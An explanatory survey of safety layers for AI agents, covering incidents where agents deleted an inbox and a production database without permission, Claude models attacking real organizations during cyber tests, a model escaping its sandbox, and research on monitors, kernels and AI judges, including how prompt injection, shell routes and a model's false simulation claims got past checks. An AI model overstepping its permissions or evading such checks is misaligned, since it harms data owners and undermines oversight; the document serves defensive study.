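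The command then sends the hosting provider a request and a credential, such as an access token, which works like a password for programs. The provider's programming interface (API) checks the token, and the storage system erases the volume.

| Level | Who can set a limit there | Information available there |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The company that trained it | The conversation and everything the tools have returned |
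| Instructions in the prompt | The agent's maker, the developer and the user, but only the model applies them | The same as for the model |
| Harness | The agent's maker and the developer | Every tool call and the conversation around it |
| Tool | Whoever wrote the tool | The details of its own calls |
| Operating system | The computer's administrator | Files, processes and network connections, but not the task |
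| Credential | Whoever creates it, within the choices the provider offers | None; it carries a fixed set of rights |
| Service interface | The provider | The request, the account and the volume's name |
| Stored data | The provider, and anyone who keeps a separate copy | The order to erase |

As with Ammann's traffic lights, the lower levels have less information but are harder to get around. The harness can compare the deletion with what the developer asked for. The operating system usually registers only an encrypted connection to the provider, and the provider cannot easily tell whether a person, a script or an agent sent the request. But a check in the storage system covers requests from all programs, not just those that go through the harness.

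The model is the controller in this arrangement. Prompt instructions are text the controller reads, so they are not a safety layer, although developers often use them as one.

### Instructions that drop out of the context

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked an agent to suggest what to delete from her inbox, but not to act until she told it to. Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune that the agent deleted the whole inbox, and Yue had to run to the computer to stop it. The same arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue explained in a post, quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, that her real inbox was large enough to trigger *compaction*, which lost her instruction.

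A model's context, the text it can take in at one time, is limited in length. When a session gets too long, the harness compacts it by replacing the older part with a summary, which a model usually writes. The summary is meant to let the work continue, so it tends to record the state of the task and leave out rules that have not mattered recently.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured how often models break rules after their context is compacted into a summary. Each test session started with a rule, such as never to email anyone outside the company. Routine work followed, and then a request that would break the rule. With the full session in context, none of the seven models broke a rule. After one compaction, they broke the rule in 30% of sessions. In a closer analysis of five models, they never broke a rule that the summary had kept, but broke 38% of those it had dropped.

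The model that writes the summary can affect rule-breaking more than the model that acts on it. GLM-5.1 broke no rules in the main test, where it compacted its own sessions, but it broke company rules 53% of the time when it worked from summaries written by DeepSeek's model.

Compaction raised violations of general safety norms, such as not revealing a customer's social security number, by 6 percentage points, compared with 50 for rules specific to one company, such as a spending limit of $100. The increase was smaller for general norms because models often refuse to violate them without being told, whereas a company's spending limit no longer guides the model once it has dropped out of the context.

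Chen used very short summaries, so the 30% figure is not an estimate for everyday use. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that in 44 real sessions, compaction kept about 81% of the users' 269 constraints. Summaries dropped 6% of the requirements for what to build, but 37% of the instructions about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover a forgotten feature by looking at its unfinished work, but that work doesn't show what the user prohibited.

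Developers can prevent this loss by having the harness keep the rules out of the summary and reinsert them word for word after each compaction. In Chen's main test, this "pinning" reduced violations to zero. But when a fake message attributed to the system's operator cancelled the pinned rules, the models broke them in 17% of sessions. Labelling the rules as impossible to override reduced this only to 10%.

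A model can also disobey a rule that is in its context. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes an inbox test much like Yue's case. The agent deleted emails without permission in none of 100 sessions before compaction and in 30 of 100 afterwards. When the user repeated the instruction after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions.

### Checks that cover one tool

The harness and the tools can refuse an action whatever the model has read or forgotten. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, examined how well they do this by comparing agents with operating systems, which have had about five decades to develop protections against untrustworthy programs. From standard textbooks they listed 116 mechanisms, such as file permissions, memory limits and audit logs. They then looked for the counterpart of each one in today's agents:

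| Counterpart in agents | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Equivalent | 11 |
| Present, but the protection depends on the model or on a check that another route avoids | 26 |
| Present, but works differently | 14 |
| Missing | 65 |

Nine of the 116 also involve problems that operating systems never had. For example, agents consume units of text that cost money, so a runaway task can use up a budget as well as computing power.

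Agents have most of an operating system's functions. They manage files, start processes, load extensions and resume interrupted sessions. But they mostly lack an operating system's protections, including separate privilege levels, resource limits, a way to undo a half-finished task, and a log they cannot alter.

Most of these verdicts rest on Li and colleagues' analysis of documentation and design. They tested 25 of the mechanisms in 13 experiments on three coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. The results matched the analysis for 16 mechanisms and refined it for seven. The other two, which the analysis had judged missing, turned out to be partly present.

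The experiments showed that access checks applied to individual tools rather than to the whole agent. Gemini CLI's file tool refused to write outside the project folder, but its shell did not. In all five runs with a real model, the model eventually wrote the file there through the shell, in four of them after the file tool had refused. No attacker was involved. Network checks were also limited to particular tools. Two of the three agents had a web tool that checked the destination, but when permission checks were off, none of the three checked the destination for shell commands.

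Anderson required a security control to check every action (complete mediation), resist tampering, and be simple enough to verify. Li and colleagues applied these three requirements to the common defences and found that rules in the prompt meet none of them. The model may not follow the rules, other text in the context can override them, and nobody can verify how a neural network will respond to them. A sandbox on the host computer met all three, because it applies to every program the agent starts.

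The figure of 65 missing mechanisms depends on treating the agent itself as an operating system. An administrator can use the host's operating system to limit an agent's memory or network access, but Li and colleagues do not count such outside limits as the agent's own, because a sandbox confines the agent as a whole. It cannot separate the user's request from an instruction hidden in a downloaded file, since both reach the same model and lead to actions with the same permissions. The 65 mechanisms are therefore best read as protections the agent lacks internally, some of which the host computer may provide.

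The experiments also used only one model and particular versions of each agent, in automated runs without a person present. Updates may already have made some of the results out of date.

### A test environment that was open to the internet

A sandbox restricts only what someone has set it up to restrict. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during tests.

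In these tests, a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. But Anthropic and Irregular, the partner that ran the test environment, had misunderstood each other, and neither knew that the machines were connected to the internet.

One fictional company shared its name with a real company's web domain. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and obtained credentials and access to a database. It recognized that the target was real but continued. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had installed and run it. An internal research model broke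 into a third organization's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, because the models seemed to believe that everything was simulated. In September it added a fourth incident, from January, and revised this explanation, finding that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had been reckless in pursuing their task. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model's behaviour changed little, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

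Both explanations can be true, since the models behaved badly and no lower control layer stopped them. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, although it considers isolation only one of several necessary layers.

The sentence about internet access described a boundary that did not exist, and it may have made matters worse by giving the models reason to treat real companies as part of the test. Anthropic acknowledged that the models might have behaved differently if the prompt had told them they were online. It also listed steps that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, including checking every route to the internet before the tests. Trying to connect to an outside website from each test machine would probably have exposed the error.

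Anthropic later tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. The monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen did so reliably. But monitors that read the models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they accepted the model's repeated claims that it was in a simulation. Such a monitor has the same weakness as a motor drive that accepts any command marked "checked".

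Even enforced isolation has limits. Earlier in July, OpenAI had disclosed that its models escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many tasks also require internet access. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 access for a test, and the model took unauthorized actions online. Once an agent is connected, its credentials and the services at the other end have to limit what it can do.

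### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations and payments for car rental businesses, kept its data with the hosting provider Railway. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, the one its customers were using. The founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

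By Crane's account, the agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found that a credential did not match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it decided to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume. It searched for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. Crane did not know that it also allowed every other operation, including deleting volumes.

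The agent sent a single request, and the deletion took nine seconds. Railway stored a volume's backups on the volume itself, so PocketOS lost access to those too. The most recent copy it could restore was three months old. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

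The agent had written rules to follow. When Crane asked for an explanation, the model quoted a rule never to guess, and another never to run "destructive/irreversible git commands" (Git is a program that tracks changes to code) unless the user explicitly asked. It wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, had not checked, and had violated every principle it was given. Crane writes that the rules it cited are consistent with Cursor's published instructions and PocketOS's own.

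This statement, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because the model wrote it afterwards in answer to a question. Anthropic revised its account of the cybersecurity tests partly because it had relied too much on Claude's statements about its own beliefs. The agent's statement does suggest that the rules were still in the model's context. The more specific rule covered only git commands, so the model would have had to infer that it also applied to a hosting provider's volumes.

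### What Railway changed

Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives the company's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. It matches Crane's account on the main events. The agent found a token on the developer's machine, and Railway's API carried out the request as it would have for any script with a valid token.

The two accounts differ on whether Railway's tokens could be restricted. Crane complained that they could not, and that each one was effectively all-powerful. Abdelwahab replied that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, one project, or one environment within a project. The token in this case had access to the whole account, and Abdelwahab conceded that Railway had not made the choice clear.

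As Abdelwahab describes them, the narrower tokens limit where a program can act but not which operations it can perform there. If PocketOS had needed the token for its live service's domains, a token restricted to that service might still have allowed the deletion. Crane wants tokens restricted by operation too.

They also differ on the backups. Crane believed they were gone, and after more than 30 hours Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" for all customers at another location. On 27 April Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

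Railway already had a safeguard against this kind of mistake in its dashboard, the website where people manage their projects. When a customer deleted a volume there, Railway waited 48 hours before erasing it and emailed the administrators so that they could cancel the deletion. When a volume was deleted through the API, Railway erased it immediately.

Abdelwahab's earlier post, *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, shows how the gap could arise. Railway's code deleted a volume at once unless the request asked for a delay and included details such as the user's identity. Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to make refusal the default suggests the opposite, delaying every deletion unless someone with special authority waives the delay.

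Railway knew about the difference. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer deleted the wrong production volume through the API and asked for help on Railway's support forum. In that thread, *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a Railway employee answered that the API "bypasses this safeguard and deletes immediately". The documentation warned that such deletions were permanent, which might help a careful programmer but could not stop a request from someone who had not read it.

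After the PocketOS incident, Railway applied the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API and to the deletion of backups. It said it would reconsider how customers create tokens. Abdelwahab also recommends that agents use a separate connection with short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, and claims that an agent cannot "go rogue" through it. An agent that finds an ordinary token on disk, as this one did, could bypass that connection, but its deletions would still be delayed because the delay applies whichever route the request takes.

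The delay needs no information about the agent or its task, like the Therac-25's single-pulse circuit, which did not use the prescription. The database is still unavailable until someone restores it, and the delay helps only if someone notices the deletion within 48 hours. In the simplified code in Railway's earlier post, a signal could end the wait and delete the volume immediately. If an agent's token could send such a signal, the agent could bypass the delay.

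PocketOS could not have added the delay itself, because only Railway controlled the storage system. But it could have kept a recent backup with another provider, out of reach of any token on the developer's machine.

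## How are safety kernels for AI agents built, and what do tests of them show?

A company like PocketOS can also put its own check between its agent and everything the agent can reach. In 2026, researchers published several designs that place this check on the agent's tool calls, in a verified program that keeps a record of earlier calls, at the edge of a virtual machine, or in the operating system's kernel.

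### A gate on each tool call

In most agents, the model chooses a tool call, reads the result and chooses the next one. Guerin and Guerin (2026), in *KAIJU*, split this work in two. A model plans the calls, and compiled code carries out the plan. Before each call, the code checks four values, none of which the model sets:

- *Scope* is the list of tools the agent may use. The operator sets it and can also cap the impact of each tool.
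- *Impact* is how much a call changes: 0 for reading, 1 for writing and 2 for deleting. The tool's author defines it.
- *Intent* is the highest impact the current task may have. Whoever starts the task sets it.
- *Clearance* is permission to act on a particular resource, such as one zone of airspace for a drone. An outside server grants or refuses it.

A call to tool *t* with details *p* by user *u* may run only if

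t ∈ S, I(t, p) ≤ min(σ, c) and C(t, p, u) = allow

where S is the scope, I the impact, σ the intent, c the operator's cap on that tool, and C the clearance server's answer.

Suppose a user asks the agent to delete /tmp/test.txt in a task with an intent of 1, and the model plans the shell command `rm /tmp/test.txt`. The shell is in scope, so the call passes the first check. Deleting has an impact of 2, above the task's limit, so the call fails the second check and the gate refuses it without querying the clearance server. If the user had explicitly raised the intent to 2, the call would pass the second check unless the operator had capped the shell at 1. If it passed, the clearance server would decide, and the gate would refuse the call if the server did not respond.

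The weak point is the impact number. A shell can run any command, so the gate has to work out the impact by matching the command's text against patterns. Guerin and Guerin list this as a limitation. A deletion written as a short Python program, for example, might not match. When the gate refuses a call, the model is told only that the step failed, so that it cannot probe the rules. But after any failure, the system automatically asks a model for another way to do the step, with different details or a different tool. The system may therefore keep trying ways around a refusal with no sign that the call was refused, and the patterns may miss one of the new attempts.

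Guerin and Guerin assume that the model may make mistakes or fall for *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads. They trust the tool authors, the clearance server, whoever sets the intent, and the gate's code, which nobody has formally verified. They report that the gate adds less than a millisecond and describe this as "safety at no cost". But their tests measured speed and answer quality, not how well the gate works. None included an attack or counted refusals of legitimate calls, and every version they compared ran behind the same gate.

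### A verified core that remembers earlier calls

A gate that judges each call separately cannot limit how often the agent does something or check where a value came from. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, built a monitor that can do both. In their main example, an agent has to send the public part of a private report to Alice, once. Text that the agent reads along the way may tell it to send the whole report, use another address or send the message again. When the agent tries to send, the monitor works through these steps:

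1. It checks that the message came from the program that removes the private fields. An identical text from anywhere else does not qualify.
2. It checks that the address matches the one returned by a particular directory lookup.
3. It checks that both the user's permissions and the application's permissions still allow one send.
4. It deducts the send from both, and only then runs the mail tool. A failed send still counts, because the monitor may not know whether the message left.

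The core of the monitor is written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs about programs. The proofs show, for example, that no permission goes over its limit and that a message has the required origin.

Changes to a monitor's rules can go wrong in unexpected ways. Suppose a task has one permission to delete B and another to delete A, each usable once, and the monitor uses the first one that fits. A developer widens the first permission to cover A or B. If the agent then deletes A first, it uses up the widened permission and can't delete B, so a workflow that used to succeed fails. The change also lets the agent delete A twice. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues wrote 51 rule changes to test their checker for such problems. It certified all 21 that kept existing workflows intact and none of the 30 that broke one.

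The proofs hold only if the application correctly describes what each tool does, which data are confidential and which directory is reliable, and if every relevant action goes through the monitor. The Python code that passes calls to the core has not been proved correct. It does not isolate the monitor from arbitrary Python in the same process, so the design suits an agent with a fixed list of tools better than one that runs its own code in that process.

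A correct core can still accept messages it should reject if its policy is incomplete. An early version of the researchers' rules required the message to be public but did not require it to come from the program that removes private fields. When the researchers replayed calls that agents had made under attack, the core accepted five messages with content from elsewhere. A simple guard they had written by hand rejected all five. Adding the missing rule fixed the problem.

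The trials with live agents compared Agenra with the hand-written guard and with no guard. Without a guard, a fixed set of attacks got the model Qwen to leak the private report in 15 of 20 runs, and the model Hermes in 1 of 20. Both guards reduced this to zero. With no attack, the agents delivered the report in every run. Under attack, Qwen completed the delivery in 5 of 20 runs and Hermes in 10 of 20, with or without a guard, so the guards prevented the leak but did not help the agents finish the task. In a separate set of trials with Claude models on GitHub tasks, no attack succeeded even without a guard, so those trials showed no security benefit. The monitor adds little delay. A whole workflow of three to five calls took 1.3 to 3 milliseconds, not counting the model's own time.

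### Holding actions at the edge of a virtual machine

A coding agent can write a script that does things no tool description mentions. In *KAIROS*, Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) therefore run the whole agent inside a virtual machine and put the monitor outside it. The monitor receives the same file operations and network requests whether the agent uses a tool or its own script.

The monitor can release an action, refuse it, or hold it until there is more evidence. Suppose Alice asks an agent to set up a code repository, and the agent follows an online guide that an attacker wrote. The guide tells it to install a hook, a script that runs whenever someone saves a new version of the code:

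1. The hook comes from an untrusted source, so the policy cannot approve it. But many honest guides install hooks too, so refusing them all would prevent legitimate work. The monitor writes the hook to a temporary copy of the files that only the agent can use.
2. The agent carries on and saves a version of the code. The hook runs and tries to send Alice's private key to the attacker.
3. The policy refuses this request.
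4. A second AI model, the "oracle", reviews the held hook together with this evidence and discards it.

Kairos, like the monitors that Ligatti and colleagues described, can hold a request only if the agent can continue without the real answer. When the agent needs that answer, for example when it downloads a page, the monitor has to decide immediately.

Kairos guarantees that nothing leaves the virtual machine unless the monitor releases it, even if the agent is completely hostile. This depends on the host computer, the virtual machine and the monitor working correctly. It also depends on trusting the model provider, because the provider's traffic is logged but not blocked. Kairos does not guarantee that the monitor releases the right things. The monitor traces data by comparing text, so it could miss a stolen key that the agent encoded before sending.

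Hempel and colleagues tested Kairos on three public benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Attacks that succeeded, no defence | Attacks that succeeded, Kairos | Ordinary tasks completed, no defence | Ordinary tasks completed, Kairos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (629 attacks) | 47.0% | 2.7% | 82.7% | 85.1% |
| AgentDyn (560 attacks, open-ended tasks) | 37.8% | 1.7% | 53.3% | 51.7% |
| AutoDojo (389 attacks, rewritten to beat the defence) | 52.4% | 8.8% | 66.7% | 65.3% |

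Kairos lowered task completion mainly on open-ended tasks under attack, where the agent completed 37% of tasks with it and 56% without it. Later steps sometimes depended on an action that the monitor was still holding. The monitor added about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2 milliseconds per network request. Consulting the oracle increased the amount of text the models processed by about 18% in ordinary runs.

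These benchmarks simulate their tools inside one program, so there was no virtual machine for the agent to break out of. The researchers connected Kairos through an adapter that passed it named tool calls. In real use, the monitor would receive only file operations and requests, which carry less information about what the agent is doing. The attack results therefore support the method for deciding what to release but do not test the boundary.

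### A check inside the operating system

Many tools for governing agents are software libraries that run in the same process as the agent. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) shows that the agent's program can defeat them with very little code, by leaving the library out, replacing its checking function or changing the verdict from "blocked" to "allowed". *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which its makers say works at the level of the application, not the operating system kernel.

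Son built a safety check into the kernel of Anima OS, an experimental operating system. It screens tool calls made through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The kernel first checks the call's format, whether the agent is allowed to use the tool, how often the agent has used it, and whether the call contains known attack phrases. A language model then reads the call, and the kernel compares the probabilities the model assigns to "safe" and "dangerous" as the next word. Finally, the kernel applies 12 fixed rules. If the language model is unavailable, the kernel blocks every call.

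The threat in this design is the agent, which may be hijacked or hostile. The trusted parts include the kernel, the compiler that isolates the agent, and the language model, whose file the system loads without checking a signature. The kernel has about 194,000 lines of code, so it is far from the small, fully analysed mechanism that Anderson's panel had in mind.

In the first version of the paper, Son claimed that the kernel checked all 123 paths from the agent to the system. Son then wrote a program to list the paths and test whether the kernel checked each one. The program found 59 paths, and the kernel checked 43 of them. Ten of the others need no check, because they only read harmless information or touch no protected resource. The remaining six bypass the check, and they include operations that fetch data, store data and send messages. Son replaced the original claim with one that covers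 only tool calls and the interface of the agent's sandbox. The six open paths belong to a separate interface for ordinary programs. Agenra's proofs assume that no path bypasses the check.

Son wrote and labelled 101 tool calls to test the kernel's decisions. The kernel stopped 30 of the 37 dangerous calls and blocked 9 of the 64 harmless ones. Without the language model, it stopped only 10 dangerous calls. The published scores imply that it still blocked nine harmless ones, so the fixed checks caused all nine false alarms. One dangerous call that got through hid every file in a website's main folder by renaming them. The command resembled routine tidying, and the model rated it safe.

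The language model accounts for nearly all the delay, about 0.36 seconds per check in one set-up. At that speed, the system can approve fewer than three calls per second across all its agents. On Anima OS itself, with longer prompts, a check took 2.6 seconds.

### What coding agents ship today

Commercial coding agents mostly rely on permission modes, which determine when the agent has to ask a person. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Claude Code originally asked before every file write and shell command by default. Some developers found this so disruptive that they turned off all permission checks. As a compromise, auto mode has an AI classifier review each tool call before it runs. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, it became the default for individual and team plans in August 2026, while business customers on other plans still had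 to opt in.

The classifier is meant to catch actions like those in Anthropic's internal incident log. Agents had deleted branches of a shared code repository after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to alter a production database. Anthropic describes all of these as overeager attempts to help.

Users can tell the classifier which web domains, code repositories and cloud storage to treat as internal. By default, it treats only the current repository as internal, according to gu-log (2026), a site that summarized Anthropic's technical account. The list works as a network limit, but a model has to interpret it, and Anthropic also advises developers to use an operating-system sandbox.

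OpenAI's Codex has such a sandbox, which on Linux uses the standard tools bubblewrap and Landlock to restrict which files a command can reach. *ParseGap* (2026) tested the command checkers of eight coding agents and found 15 defects. In seven of them, the checker and the shell interpreted the same text differently, so the checker could approve a harmless-looking command that did something else when the shell ran it. The tests also covered a Codex configuration in which the command policy switched the sandbox off for the cases tested, so a mistake in the command check could also remove the sandbox's protection.

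Another outside test examined third-party routers, which some companies use to carry their traffic with model providers. A compromised router can insert actions into the model's replies. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) tested this attack on Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode. No permission mode prevented the inserted actions. Some modes use an AI reviewer, but its messages went through the same router, so the attacker could alter its verdict too. Claude Code's "plan" mode is supposed to be read-only, but it enforced this only through instructions in the prompt.

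### Does a second AI model count as an independent layer?

The best argument for an AI judge is that some dangers depend on what an action means. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes an agent that has to free up disk space. It finds a folder called "backups/active", assumes the name refers to backups still in progress, and deletes the contents, which are the only copies the company could use to restore its database. The agent has permission to delete files there, and the command is well formed. Someone could write a rule to protect that folder, but only if they thought of the danger beforehand, whereas a judge that knows what the folder is for could object without such a rule.

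Two of the four designs provide evidence for this argument. Son's kernel stopped three times as many dangerous calls with its language model as without it, so the model mainly added protection. In Kairos, the oracle mainly made the protection usable. When Hempel and colleagues removed the oracle and refused everything the policy could not approve, attacks succeeded about as rarely as before, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 85% to 43%.

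Claude Code's classifier has the most published error rates:

| Test of auto mode | Actions | Harmful or unauthorized actions missed | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: ordinary calls | 10,000 | – | 0.4% |
| Anthropic: real cases of overeager agents | 52 | 17% | – |
| Anthropic: artificial data thefts | 1,000 | 5.7% | – |
| Outside stress test: all actions | 253 | 81.0% | 19.8% |
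| Outside stress test: actions that reached the classifier | 160 | 70.3% | 31.9% |

The classifier works in two stages, and the second rechecks what the first flags. According to gu-log, the second stage reduced false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% of ordinary calls but raised the share of overeager actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% figure is based on only 52 examples, so the true share missed could be roughly 9% to 30%.

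BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* explains that the stress test gave much worse results because it was designed to place permitted and forbidden targets side by side. The test's rates are not estimates for everyday use, but they do show that the classifier is weak at deciding exactly how far a user's permission extends, which was the question in the PocketOS deletion.

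*Ajar* (2026), a benchmark of agent defences, also found that auto mode allowed every call the researchers tried when they put the instruction to make it in the user's own message. That is reasonable for a classifier that checks whether the user wanted the action. But unlike Railway's 48-hour delay, the classifier may not protect users from their own mistakes.

A judge can also fail because it was trained for a different task. *Parallax* (2026) describes a system that blocked 18 of 50 legitimate actions at its highest security setting. A classifier trained to recognize prompt injection in ordinary text caused 14 of those blocks. It labelled routine file writes and emails as attacks, with a reported confidence of 100%. By default, the system sends such actions to a different evaluator, and with that setting it blocked none of the 50.

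A judge's independence depends partly on what it reads. According to the newsletter *Anthropic Unveils 'Auto Mode' for Claude Code*, auto mode's classifier does not receive the results of tool calls, so instructions hidden in a web page cannot reach it directly. The outside evaluator Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt-injection attempts against Claude Code in auto mode and none succeeded, though the agent's own resistance may explain part of this. Without tool results, the classifier may also lack facts it needs, such as whether a disk belongs to the test system or the live one.

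Kairos's oracle reads untrusted text because it needs the evidence. The rewritten attacks that still succeeded were aimed at tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document. The oracle accepted the attacker's instructions in that document as the user's wishes. The same text misled both the agent and the oracle, which makes this a common-cause failure. Anthropic's monitors failed in a similar way when they accepted Mythos 5's repeated claims that it was in a simulation.

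There is little evidence on how often an agent and its judge make the same mistakes because of shared training. Hempel and colleagues paired three sizes of one Qwen model as agent and judge, and scored each pair on attacks stopped and tasks completed. The largest and smallest agents scored worst when judged by the same model. The middle-sized agent scored equally well when judged by the same model and by the largest. All three models belong to the same family, so the test could not show how much a judge from another developer would help.

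He and Yu assume that judges built on the same model fail together unless evidence shows otherwise, so they propose a panel of different models with different roles, such as security auditor and database administrator. In their tests, a single judge approved 18.5% of unsafe changes and the panel approved 0.3%. These figures exclude scenarios the researchers considered ambiguous, where judgement matters most. The panel took 1.5 to 4 seconds.

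Engineers can also calculate risk without assuming independence. In an example by Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, an agent wants to send a summary of two messages to an outside service. A classifier puts the chance that the first is confidential at 45% and the second at 25%. A monitor that blocks only messages above 50% would let both through. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one is confidential is

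1 − 0.55 × 0.75 ≈ 0.59

If nobody knows how they are related, it could be as high as 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70. The researchers' monitor calculates this kind of upper limit for a whole chain of actions and blocks the next action if the limit is too high. This avoids underestimating the risk but blocks more legitimate work. The method also assumes an attacker cannot influence the classifier's mistakes, which is doubtful for a judge that reads the attacker's text.

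The text, connection or training that misleads an agent may also mislead an AI judge, even one that runs in a separate process and receives different information. An AI judge is therefore not an independent layer in the way a motor drive is. It can still be useful within fixed limits. Kairos's oracle, for example, decides only the cases that the policy leaves open and cannot overturn a refusal. If it crashes or gives an unreadable answer, that counts as a refusal.

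*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) sets similar bounds in a system where each tool call must come with a machine-checked proof that it respects an agreement. Some terms need judgement, such as whether a hotel suits a family. For these, both parties choose an AI model in advance and accept its verdict as true. The system records the verdict, so the agent cannot keep querying the model until it gets a better one. The proof then guarantees that the agent kept to the agreement given the model's verdict, even if that verdict was wrong.

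### Where the evidence comes from

Nearly all the results for the four designs come from the people who built them. Kairos has the strongest evidence, because other researchers wrote its benchmarks and one of those benchmarks adapts its attacks to the defence. But the attacker in that benchmark could see only whether an attack had worked, while the paper's threat model assumes an attacker who knows the design and the policy. The Kairos researchers also ran each configuration only once. Son was the only person who labelled the test calls for Governed MCP, and Agenra's designers wrote both their rule changes and their main attacks. None of the four papers reports how its system performed in everyday use.

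There is some evidence from everyday use of Claude Code, but it comes from Anthropic and its customers. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, one customer's team found that about 10% of its sessions since mid-May 2026 included a refusal by the classifier, but this figure doesn't measure how often the classifier was right. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) points out that makers' tests tend to cover one product on a closed set of cases.

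The outside tests are mostly less favourable. They are designed to find weaknesses, so their failure rates are probably higher than a typical user would experience. But a defect in a command checker or a shared connection is real even if it rarely causes harm.

*Shall We Approve?* (2026) measures both missed dangers and needless refusals. It pairs each of its 102 dangerous tasks with a harmless task that has the same request and command and differs only in the code of the tool the command runs. A judge that reads only the command cannot tell the two tasks apart.

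The evidence is stronger on where to put a safety check than on how accurate its decisions are. A few lines of code can bypass a check that runs in the agent's own process. Enforcing the check from outside the process blocks those bypasses, provided someone has identified the remaining routes around it. There is still little data on how often any of these systems would make the right decision about an unfamiliar action in real work.

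## Where does the comparison between machines and AI agents break down?

The dangers Ammann wanted to prevent at a traffic light depend on colours and times, so he could write its limits in those terms. Agents that pay invoices, edit databases and send emails are harder to confine. A low layer may be unable to detect the harm they do from what it can measure, and it may lack the facts that determine whether an action is safe. There may be no safe state to fall back on, and an agent may look for a way around a refusal. Stock markets have faced versions of these problems for years, and US law already requires numeric limits outside the trading software.

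### A permitted payment can still be fraud

Suppose a company lets an agent pay its suppliers. The company's bank refuses any single payment above $5,000 and any total above $10,000 a day. A criminal sends the agent a forged invoice for $4,800, and the agent pays it. The bank allows the payment because it is within both limits. No cap can distinguish it from an honest payment of the same size. In contrast, limiting the packaging machine's speed limits the danger directly, because its speed is what injures people.

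Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, turn this problem into a general argument. They hold that no single layer can make an agent safe, because the facts that a safety check needs become available at three different times. In their example, a caregiver asks a robot to visit three rooms before 3 p.m., check on the residents, bring water if needed, and not disturb anyone's rest:

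1. Before the robot moves, a checker can compare its plan with the caregiver's request and the home's rules. It rejects a plan that leaves out the water or takes the robot through a bathroom with its cameras on.
2. Once sensors report on the surroundings, a second checker can decide whether the robot may act there. It blocks the visit to Room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way, and sets a maximum speed for a dim corridor.
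3. While the robot moves, a third checker can measure distances and forces. It stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor and limits the force of its arm as it hands over the water.

The proof covers what happens if engineers merge two of these stages. If they merge the first and second by checking the surroundings before the sensors report, the program has to guess the state of the world or refuse almost everything. If they instead postpone the check on intent until the sensors report, the robot may already have started on a forbidden plan. If they merge the second and third, permission to operate could change with every reading, and the motion controller would have nothing stable to rely on. If they merge the first and third, the program still has to do the two checks one after the other, and the surroundings go unchecked.

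The result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Bensalem and colleagues accept that one component could perform all three checks in sequence, though they would still count these as three stages. They also build much of the conclusion into their requirements, such as the rule that someone must approve the plan before any observation of the world. Many software agents instead read something, decide on a step, and read again, so questions about intent keep coming up during the task.

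The argument still applies to the forged invoice. The company asked the agent to pay invoices, so the forged one may pass a check on intent. A check on the surroundings could find that the supplier's account number changed last week. The bank's caps correspond to the third stage, because only the bank has a reliable record of how much has left the account today.

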